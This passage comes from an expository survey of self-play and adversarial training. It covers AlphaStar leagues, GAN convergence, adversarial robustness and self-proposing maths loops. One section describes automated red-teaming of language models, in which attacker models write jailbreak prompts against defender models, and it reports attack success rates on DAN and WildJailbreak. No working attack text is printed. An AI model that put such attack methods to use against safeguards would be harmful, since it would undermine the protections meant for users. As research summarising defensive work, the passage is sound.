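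The samples are tiny compared with the number of strategies in each game. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ pure strategies that behave differently. The StarCraft data are a special case because they came from AlphaStar's training. Later agents had trained to beat the weakest ones, which makes the weakest look as though they were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore describe the result as a study of AlphaStar's training rather than of StarCraft.

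Human games provide better evidence. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analysed over a billion online chess games and found the same shape, with cycles most common at ratings of roughly 1,300 to 1,700, where most players are. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles make it harder for players to improve, though finding most players where cycles are most common doesn't prove this by itself. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

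Samples drawn from human games or ordinary search programs are unlikely to include opponents built to exploit one strong player. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat its adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle suggests that Go may appear to have few cycles at high levels of play only because the samples leave out such opponents.

### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar is the best-known attempt to train a large population for a game with many cycles. All its agents started by imitating human games. They then trained for 44 days in a league, which regularly saved frozen copies of them as new opponents and eventually held almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues gave the agents three roles:

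| Role | Number | Opponents | Return to the human-trained starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Current main agents, past players and old exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Main agents | Every time the league saves a copy |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | 25% chance when the league saves a copy |

Main agents have to become strong against everyone. An exploiter only has to find a weakness, and its strategy can be easy to beat. Once the league has saved a copy, main agents that lose to it meet it often, because their choice of past opponents favours difficult ones. The probability of choosing opponent $B$ for agent $A$ is proportional to

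$$\big(1-P(A\text{ beats }B)\big)^p.$$

With $p=2$, if an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. The agent therefore plays against a rare but effective counter-strategy more often than it would if it chose opponents with equal probability.

The exploiters were not trained to be good all-round players, but they made the main agents considerably stronger. In the smaller test setting, a league of main agents alone reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The last version would be expected to score about 84% against the first.

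But much of the league's variety came from human play. Without human data, the program reached only 149 Elo, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" opponent. Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it becomes weaker, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of decisions needed to use them well. AlphaStar therefore started from human play, was penalized for straying from it, and in some games was rewarded for following building plans taken from human games.

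The final agents reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Training also showed little sign of cycling. The equilibrium mixture of all players saved so far consisted mostly of recent ones, whereas a cycle would have kept bringing old players back. But newer players were still displacing older ones, so this is not evidence that the league had converged.

The league also did not necessarily find every weakness. AlphaStar's human opponents did not know whom they were playing, so they could not study it over a series of games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

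### A diverse AlphaZero team

Chess has fewer cycles among strong players, so variety has to help in some other way. The system in *Diversifying AI* uses one AlphaZero-style network to represent a team of ten players. The network receives the player's number along with the board position, and can therefore play differently for each. Each player $i$ except player 0 receives a reward for reaching positions that differ from those of the most similar teammate, $j$:

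$$r_i=\left[1-\left(\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right]\phi\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j).$$

Here $\phi$ describes where the pieces stand after a move and whether the players can still castle, and $\psi_i$ is the average of these descriptions over player $i$'s games. The final product is positive when a position is more typical of player $i$ than of its teammate.

The bracket controls how different the players become. At half the threshold distance $\ell_0$, it equals 7/8, so the reward pushes the players apart. At $\ell_0$ it is zero, so training can focus on winning. At 1.2 times $\ell_0$ it is about −0.73, which pulls the players back together. Without such a limit, a system that rewards both winning and being different often produces players that are strong or varied, but not both.

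The players developed different styles, castling at different times, arranging their pawns differently and choosing different moves in common openings. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 1.26 different moves per position without search, 2.45 with 400 search simulations and 1.65 with 100,000. Variety peaked at a middling level of play, which fits the spinning top hypothesis. But the team had trained with 400 simulations, so the diversity reward may have worked best under those conditions.

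The researchers tested the team on puzzles that people had collected because they are hard for computers. In a smaller training setup, ordinary AlphaZero solved about 4% of one set of 53 puzzles, even with a million simulations per position. When it could start self-play games from the puzzle positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96%. Ordinary AlphaZero therefore failed because normal self-play almost never reached such positions, not because the network couldn't represent the answers.

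To use the diverse team on a puzzle, the researchers let every player search and then chose one player's answer by a rule that compared their search results. In the full-scale setup, the team solved about 9% more puzzles than player 0 on the Hard Talkchess set and about 2% more on puzzles from Lichess, a chess website. On the other three sets it made little or no difference. Counting a puzzle as solved if any player found the answer gave larger gains on all five sets, so the team often had a correct answer that the rule failed to pick. Giving one player several attempts helped less than using different players, which suggests that the differences in style mattered and not just the extra attempts.

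The team was also stronger in matches against an ordinary AlphaZero that had trained on the same total number of games:

| Who plays for the team | Score | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0, the best single player | 54.25% | 30 |
| A player selected for each opening | 57.18% | 50 |
| The best player for each opening, known in advance | 58.6% | 60 |

Player 0 was the only player trained purely to win, and it was also the strongest overall. Rewarding a player for being different seems to make that player somewhat weaker, while having varied teammates helps the one that only tries to win. But the researchers trained only one full-scale version of each system, so some of the 30 Elo could be ordinary variation between training runs.

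The 50 Elo gain comes from specialisation, since player 0 was not the best player in any particular opening. Because the selection used results from many other games against the same opponent from the same opening, it would probably help less against an unfamiliar opponent.

The researchers also tried more elaborate ways of choosing which players train against each other, but these brought no substantial gain over ordinary self-play or PSRO. *Diversifying AI* suggests this may be because chess is transitive, in which case methods designed for cyclic games would help little. The human data show that chess isn't transitive at every level of play, but it may be roughly transitive among players as strong as these.

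### Programs that evolve to fight each other

Core War is a game in which small computer programs, called warriors, share one memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify warriors. In each round, an evolutionary search looked for a new warrior that could defeat all the previous rounds' winners together. The search sorted warriors by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best one of each type. This can preserve poor warriors of unusual types, which can be useful steps towards good ones. When the researchers removed the sorting, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

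Training against a changing set of opponents made warriors more widely effective. In a separate test with one fixed opponent per run, a typical winner defeated or tied with only 28% of human-designed warriors. When the set of opponents grew each round, successive winners could handle more and more human-designed warriors they had not faced in training. Keeping the full history of opponents also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77% compared with training only against the latest winner.

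The researchers then compared 96 runs that started from different warriors. They described each winner's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors, and found that the runs became more alike in behaviour over time. The variation in code between runs, measured by a model that turns text into numbers, stayed about the same throughout.

This convergence was weak, did not appear in every run, and was visible only in many runs combined. If the fitted trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, but this is partly a result of the method, since each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a growing crowd. That effect alone would not make separate runs more alike, so the similarity between runs is better evidence of a common direction than the slowdown.

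Both measures are indirect. Two warriors can get similar scores with different tactics, so their behaviour may have converged less than their scores. The code measure is based on the program's text, which can vary without affecting how the program runs. An observer who wants better warriors would therefore have found less and less that was new, but one interested in different ways of writing them might still have learned something.

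## Generative adversarial networks and adversarial training

Contests between learners can also serve an outside purpose. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use a contest to learn to produce realistic data, usually images, and adversarial training uses one to make a model harder to attack. GAN training has a natural end because its target, the real data, is fixed. Adversarial training has no natural end as long as someone can find a new attack.

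### What a perfect GAN would produce

A GAN's generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and its discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ be the probabilities that the real data and the generator produce image $x$. That image contributes $p_{\text{data}}\log D+p_g\log(1-D)$ to $V$, and setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

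$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, and the generator's images are just as realistic, but 90% of them are cats. The best discriminator then gives a cat a 36% chance of being real and a dog an 83% chance. The generator can lower $V$ by producing more dogs.

*Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows what happens when one puts $D^*$ back into $V$. With $m$ as the average of the two distributions, the generator's loss becomes

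$$-\log4+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\Vert m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_g\Vert m).$$

The Kullback–Leibler terms are never negative, and both are zero only when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image, and neither network can improve. The proof that training converges to this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best response at every step. In the experiments of *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, the discriminator took only one step per generator step.

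Learning is therefore designed to end when training fully succeeds. The generator can still produce images it has never produced before by drawing new random numbers, but a learner could get the same knowledge from more real data. These images may also be copies of training images. A generator that returned each training image equally often would match the training set perfectly and produce nothing new. A useful generator has to capture what the training images have in common without copying them.

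### A GAN with one parameter per network

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show why training may never reach this ideal end. In their example, the Dirac-GAN, every real data point is the number 0 and the generator always outputs a single number $\theta$. The discriminator gives an input $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score means that the input looks more fake. The generator lowers and the discriminator raises

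$$L=f(\psi\theta)+f(0),\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

With infinitesimally small steps, the parameters follow

$$\dot\theta=-f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi,\qquad\dot\psi=f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta.$$

The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$. Near it, $f'(\psi\theta)$ is close to $f'(0)=1/2$, so the motion is approximately linear, with the matrix

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\f'(0)&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2+f'(0)^2=0$, so $\lambda=\pm f'(0)\,i$. The real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so the parameters circle the equilibrium without approaching it, as they do in the game with losses $xy$ and $-xy$. One turn near the equilibrium takes about 12.6 units of time.

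The parameters circle because the discriminator's slope $\psi$ is largest when the generator is correct, at $\theta = 0$. While $\theta$ is above 0, the discriminator learns an ever larger slope, which pushes $\theta$ down and makes it overshoot 0. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the process repeats on the other side.

A gradient penalty discourages steep discriminators. Subtracting $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective adds $-\gamma\psi$ to $\dot\psi$, which changes the lower right entry of $J$ from 0 to $-\gamma$. The eigenvalues now solve $\lambda^2+\gamma\lambda+f'(0)^2=0$:

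$$\lambda=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}.$$

For any positive $\gamma$, both real parts are negative, so training converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and the steps are small enough. With $\gamma=0.1$, the parameters spiral inwards, and their distance from the equilibrium roughly halves each turn. At the critical value $\gamma=2|f'(0)|=1$, the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows learning again. With $\gamma=10$, one eigenvalue is about −0.025, so part of the error takes about 40 units of time to shrink by a factor of 2.7, compared with about 2 units at the critical value.

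Mescheder and colleagues prove a similar local convergence result for larger GANs that penalise the discriminator's slope on either real or generated images. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any deviation, and that training starts near the equilibrium. Earlier work proved local convergence without a penalty for data that spread smoothly over the whole space of possible inputs. Photographs probably occupy only a thin part of that space, and the ordinary loss does not flatten the discriminator in directions that lead out of it.

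### Real networks can stop away from equilibrium

Theory alone cannot show whether large networks behave like the Dirac-GAN. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) trained GANs on handwritten digits and small photographs and examined the gradients around the best version from each run. They found the predicted rotation, but also attraction. Most runs had come close to a stable stationary point, where the gradients vanish and toward which training pulls nearby parameters.

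These points were not even local Nash equilibria. The generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, so it could have reduced the loss by moving in some directions if the discriminator had stayed still.

One of their examples shows how such a point can be stable. The generator controls two numbers, $a$ and $b$, the discriminator controls $c$, and the stationary point is $a=b=1$, $c=0$. While $c$ stays at 0, the generator's loss is $(b-1)^2-\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, so the generator can lower its loss by moving $a$ away from 1. But if $a$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, the discriminator responds by lowering $c$. Once $c$ is below about $-\delta$, the generator's gradient changes sign and pushes $a$ back toward 1.

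A GAN can stop learning at a point where one of its two networks could still improve if the other stopped updating. In experiments by Berard and colleagues, the images were still good by the usual measures, which led them to question whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium. Their networks were small by current standards, so larger GANs may stop at a different kind of point.

### Counting distinct images with the birthday paradox

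A generator can produce good-looking images without having learned the data distribution, because it may be producing only a limited set of them. Hundreds of thousands of images are too many to check by eye, so Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number of distinct images using the birthday paradox: in a group of only 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday. In general, if $N$ possibilities are equally common, a random sample of about $\sqrt N$ items is likely to contain duplicates.

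One study drew batches of images from a generator, used software to find the most similar pairs, and judged by eye whether they were duplicates. For two GANs that produced celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests fewer than $400^2=160{,}000$ distinct faces, whereas the training set had more than 200,000 images. A third type of GAN needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million distinct faces, five times the size of the training set but far less variety than expected among human faces.

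The duplicate faces looked clearly different from the closest training images, so the generators had not simply memorised the data. The faces were new by the simplest standard, but an observer would soon have started to see the same ones again.

When Arora and Zhang made the discriminator larger and kept other settings the same, the estimated number of distinct faces the generator could produce grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits earlier theoretical work showing that a generator with a limited range of images can come close to the best possible score against a discriminator of limited size.

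The test's estimate can be too low if a generator produces a few images very often and many others rarely, but such a generator would also have failed to learn the distribution. The numbers apply only to GANs from 2017.

### Mode collapse and convergence

Mode collapse means that a generator produces little of the variety in its training data. People often discuss it together with failure to converge, but either can occur without the other. If the data are half cats and half dogs, a generator could behave in any of these ways:

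| | Stops changing | Keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Full variety | Always half cats and half dogs | Share of cats swings between 40% and 60% |
| Little variety | Only cats, permanently | Only cats for a while, then only dogs |

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tested remedies for the two problems separately. An ordinary discriminator scores each image on its own, so the generator may only need to move its images just past a single boundary, wherever that is easiest. A relativistic loss compares each generated image with a real one, which makes it harder for the generator to ignore parts of the data. To stabilise training, Huang and colleagues penalised the discriminator's slope on real images, or on both real and generated images.

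They used a data set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, so they could count how many kinds each generator produced:

| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Training diverged | Stable, 693 kinds |
| Relativistic | Training diverged | Stable, all 1,000 kinds |

With the ordinary loss and both penalties, training was stable, but the generator left out almost a third of the data, which a designer could not have detected from the loss alone.

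Huang and colleagues also prove that training with the relativistic loss converges with either penalty, but again only from a starting point near the equilibrium. In their experiment, however, the penalty on real images alone failed. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so this penalty does little to restrain the discriminator around the generated images, where the discriminator's gradient guides the generator.

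R3GAN, which combines both penalties with a more modern network, outperformed StyleGAN2, a well-known earlier GAN, on images of faces. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, was 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This is evidence that a GAN can be made more stable without sacrificing quality or variety. It doesn't show that R3GAN reached the ideal equilibrium, where the distance would be close to zero.

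### Classifiers that train on worst-case inputs

A small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier label it wrongly. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by including such changes in the training data. For a classifier $f_w$ with weights $w$, image $x$ and correct label $y$, the objective is

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

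where $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ that alters no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$. A common limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The outer minimisation trains the classifier to label the altered images correctly. Its new weights have different weaknesses, so the next search produces different images.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures how well this robustness carries over to new images by

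$$\text{gap}=\text{robust accuracy on training images}-\text{robust accuracy on test images}.$$

This gap tends to widen in long runs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but on the test images it peaks and then gradually falls. This effect, called robust overfitting, is stronger at $\varepsilon=8/255$ than at $2/255$.

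A classifier can undergo robust overfitting and still recognise objects. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared each classifier at its most robust with the version at the end of training. By the end, attacks succeeded on some test images where they had earlier failed, even though the classifier still labelled those images correctly without an attack. The paper attributes this to the classifier memorising noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit.

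This loop can keep changing and producing attacks that the classifier has not seen before, while becoming less useful to continue. Each attack is a variation on one of the same training images, so the classifier can improve by learning about those images in particular. More rounds of attack do not supply additional labelled data, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites research showing that learning to resist attacks can require far more of it than ordinary learning, even in simple models.

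Adversarial training may also give the attacker the wrong objective. Standard attacks maximise a smooth substitute for the error rate, because the error rate gives no useful gradient. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this makes commonly used attacks overestimate robustness. It proposes a version in which the attacker aims directly at misclassification while the classifier minimises the usual loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Robust overfitting disappeared in its experiments. If this result holds more widely, robust overfitting comes partly from the choice of objectives and is not an unavoidable result of long training.

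### How the variety of attacks changes over time

Developers of language models also use adversarial training. An attacker model writes prompts that try to make a defender model misbehave, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The defender then trains on these attempts. It can learn to resist only the kinds of attack it is trained on, so how much it learns depends on whether the attacker keeps finding different kinds.

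An attacker that trains against a fixed defender tends to repeat what works. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares such an attacker with one model that learns both to attack and to defend. It sorts the attacks into 35 tactics. One tactic made up 86.3% of attacks against the fixed defender, while no tactic exceeded 30% when both roles trained together. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 1.9 against the fixed defender and 4.6 with joint training.

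But joint training alone was not enough to keep the attacks varied. Variety was lowest in a version of the joint system that did not reason privately before writing its attacks.

Other experiments found less lasting benefits. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between updating an attacker and a defender. Both rewards fluctuated, then settled after about 500 steps, but by then the attacker relied on a narrow set of approaches. Two methods that encourage varied word choices did not solve the problem. These results suggest that a designer would have to reward variety in strategy, since an attacker can express the same strategy in many ways.

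Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this narrowing step by step. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The study measured how much attacks on the same request differed from one another, as a share of the difference before training:

| Attacker updates | Frozen defender | Defender also trains | Defender also trains, attacker learns at half speed |
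|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| 24 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |

When the defender was also trained, variety first rose above its starting level, peaking at 1.138 after seven updates. It then fell almost as far as it had with the frozen defender. Training the defender delayed the loss of variety by about six updates but did not prevent it. Joint training would have looked far more effective in a comparison after 12 updates than in one after 24.

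The likely cause is the reward, which in this study depended only on success. In three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates. Rewarding them makes similar attacks more common in the next round, even if the defender never changes. Tava has not tested this explanation directly, for example by adding a reward for variety.

The comparison also relies on only one run with a frozen defender and one with a learning defender. The two runs had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their variety scores already differed by 0.16. Attacks also became longer during training, which accounts for part of the measured narrowing. Adjusted for length, the final scores were 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.68 with the learning one, and their margins of error overlapped.

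Training against many opponents seems to help more than training against a single learning defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders that had different strengths, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. When the researchers trained it against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. This resembles the benefit of varied opponents in StarCraft, although the evidence for greater variety in *GPT-Red* is mostly qualitative.

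The GPT-Red experiments also showed little sign of cycling. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the defender, including old ones. The attacks became more complex over time, so the attacker was not just returning to methods that the defender had forgotten.

### Attacks that still succeed after training

In theory, joint training could produce a completely safe defender. Liu and colleagues assume that the judge gives safe responses a score of zero or more, unsafe ones a negative score, and a simple refusal exactly zero. The defender can always refuse, so at a Nash equilibrium its average score is at least zero. If some prompt led to an unsafe response, the attacker could lower the average below zero by always using that prompt, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. The guarantee covers only what the judge recognises as unsafe, and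 it does not ensure that training reaches an equilibrium.

Their trained models had clearly not reached that point. The researchers tested them with an outside attack system that adapts over several turns of conversation. Training lowered its success rate from 88% to 62% on the smallest of three models, from 88% to 80% on the middle one and from 76% to 66% on the largest. Single-turn attacks succeeded less often, but one method still worked 45% of the time on the smallest model.

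The defender in *Learning to Attack and Defend* also remained vulnerable after training against the stronger of two attackers. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded on four standard tests:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% |

The defender improved least on DAN, a set of prompts unlike those it trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may be because the training attacks covered a narrow range. If so, the rewards had levelled off because neither model had much left to learn from the other, even though many other attacks still worked.

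Rewards can also level off because one side wins too easily. When the researchers started with an untrained attacker, the defender quickly dominated, since blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. If nearly every attack fails, the results contain little information about which attacks or defences are better. Training the attacker alone first gave the defender more to learn from.

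In Tava's experiment, from the eighth round on, the defender preferred the safe response in every training example that the researchers checked at the end of each update. Yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attempts still succeeded near the end of the run. This looks much like robust overfitting, although the defender's updates were very small, and longer updates might have made it more robust.

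The strongest results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red. In an exercise based on scenarios kept out of training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against the new model succeeded. GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks and types of task it had not trained on, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, though some of its apparent failures were scoring mistakes.

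The 4% figure measures robustness against one attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had already trained on. In Go, defended programs also beat the adversaries they had trained against, but then lost to new ones trained against the finished programs. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to freeze it and train a new attacker against it. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved and plan to keep training stronger attackers and defenders.

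## Why language models that set their own problems stall

A program can learn chess or Go from its own games without anyone marking them, because the rules decide who has won. A language model that sets itself maths problems has no such rules, so it needs another way to tell which problems are useful and which answers are right. In experiments, models of 3 to 14 billion parameters trained this way improved for a few rounds, then levelled off and often got worse. These models are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

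### One round of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (2025) introduced a loop that uses no problems or answers written by people. It starts with two copies of the same language model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them one after the other in each round.

The proposer writes a batch of maths questions. The solver, which stays fixed during this stage, answers each question several times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's basic reward, in the form Wang and colleagues give, is

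$$r=1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|.$$

A question scores 1.0 if 5 of the solver's 10 answers agree, 0.4 if only 2 agree, 0.2 if 9 agree and 0 if all 10 agree. The proposer therefore learns to write questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree.

The easiest way to earn this reward would be to repeat one good question, so R-Zero subtracts a repetition penalty. It groups questions in the batch that share many short sequences of words, then penalizes each question in proportion to its group's share of the batch. With a weight of 1, each question in a group that makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25.

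The updated proposer then writes a larger set of questions, and the solver answers each of those several times too. The loop keeps only the questions on which the solver's answers partly agree. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that keeps questions with 3 to 7 matching answers out of 10.

Finally, the solver trains on the remaining questions. It writes a new group of answers to each one, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the earlier most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The update turns each reward into a score by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the answers match, they score +1 and the others score −1, so the solver becomes more likely to give the matching answer. If all of them match, every score is 0 and the solver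 learns nothing from that question.

The filter discards questions on which nine answers in ten agree and keeps those on which only four in ten do for training, even though the most common answer is more likely to be right when more answers agree.

### Checking answers by running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids majority votes by using programming tasks, which one model both sets and solves. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. For example, it might be given the output 12 and a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, and have to find an input that works, such as the list 1, 2, 3. Running the program shows whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is popular.

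The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A task the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, while one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. R-Zero could not safely reward problems this hard, because without an outside check, the solver's answers may disagree only because the question makes no sense.

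Zhao and colleagues report gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The choice between the two reward formulas may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate, similar to R-Zero's reward, which peaks at 50% agreement. Final accuracy fell by 2%.

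### Rise, plateau and decline

*R-Zero* reports a gain of 6.49 points on maths for a model with 4 billion parameters. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, got the same gain after three rounds, from 42.6% to 49.1% on average across seven maths benchmarks. By the fifth round, the average had dropped to 42.9%, almost its starting level. With 8 billion parameters, the decline was smaller, from 54.7% to 53.1%.

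Wang and colleagues, who also proved Generative Containment, ran several loops for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model and tracked accuracy on problems kept out of training:

| Loop | Best accuracy | Best round | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 43.0% | 4 | 28.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% | 9 | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% | 9 | 44.3% |

Their main example is the bare loop, which they first present as a run of R-Zero but later describe as a simpler loop of their own that compares answers with the correct ones. R-Zero itself peaked five rounds later and declined much less. The number of rounds before a peak is also hard to compare between papers, because there is no standard amount of training per round. R-Zero peaked at round 3 in Li's experiments and at round 9 in Wang's.

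After its peak, the model in the bare loop became less consistent and also stopped finding solutions that it could find earlier. Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 test problems. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

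Even the early gains from self-play may come mostly from models becoming more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Chae and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. Models trained with Absolute Zero solved more problems than the original models when both had few attempts. When both had many, the trained models solved slightly fewer, but that difference was not statistically significant.

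### Measuring how much one round adds to the last

Wang and colleagues measure new information with what they call "learnable information gain". In the bare loop, it reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. "Round-to-round information gain" is a more precise name, because the measure compares each round only with the one before.

To calculate it, they train a small language model, $q$, on the questions and answers from the previous round. They then measure how much worse it predicts the new round's text than the old. If $p_{t-1}$ and $p_t$ are the distributions of text in the two rounds, the gain is

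$$C_t=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}[-\log q(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{t-1}}[-\log q(x)].$$

Since $-\log q=-\log p+\log(p/q)$, the average loss of $q$ on data from any distribution $p$ is $H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$. Substituting this into both terms gives

$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\Vert q)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{t-1}\Vert q)+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1}).$$

If the small model has learned the previous round's distribution exactly, then $q=p_{t-1}$, the second term is zero, and

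$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\Vert p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1}).$$

The gain is therefore the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. (Wang and colleagues average everything per token, which doesn't affect the argument.)

A toy example shows what this measure rewards. Suppose every problem is either algebra or geometry, chosen at random, and nothing else about it varies. In bits per problem, the gains are:

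| Share of algebra, previous round | Share of algebra, new round | Divergence | Entropy change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.74 | +0.53 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.15 | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.54 | 0 | 2.54 |

In the second row, the loop has started choosing topics effectively at random. The gain is large, even though the data have only become more random. A proposer that began writing gibberish could score well for the same reason. In the third row, the data go from random to more predictable, and the gain is zero. A loop that loses variety, as in the fourth row, can have a negative gain.

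The last row is a problem if the loop then switches back. As in the rock-paper-scissors cycle, a loop that alternates between mostly algebra and mostly geometry would gain 2.54 bits every round forever, although nothing is new after the second round. Fitting $q$ to all earlier rounds would solve this case. After one round of each kind, $q$ would give both topics a probability of one half, and the gain would be zero.

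The measure worked better in practice than these theoretical weaknesses suggest. Wang and colleagues set an alarm to go off when the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value. In the three loops above and three others, it went off one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. It also went off one round before the peak with a different 8-billion-parameter model and in a loop that wrote code. Matching the lengths of texts and standardising their format did not change when the alarm went off, so the measure probably did not reflect only superficial changes.

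The alarm came too late, two rounds after the peak, when a loop switched from maths to code midway and the small model had trained only on maths. Retraining the small model on the first round of code fixed this, but someone had to know that the task had changed.

### Epiplexity from round to round

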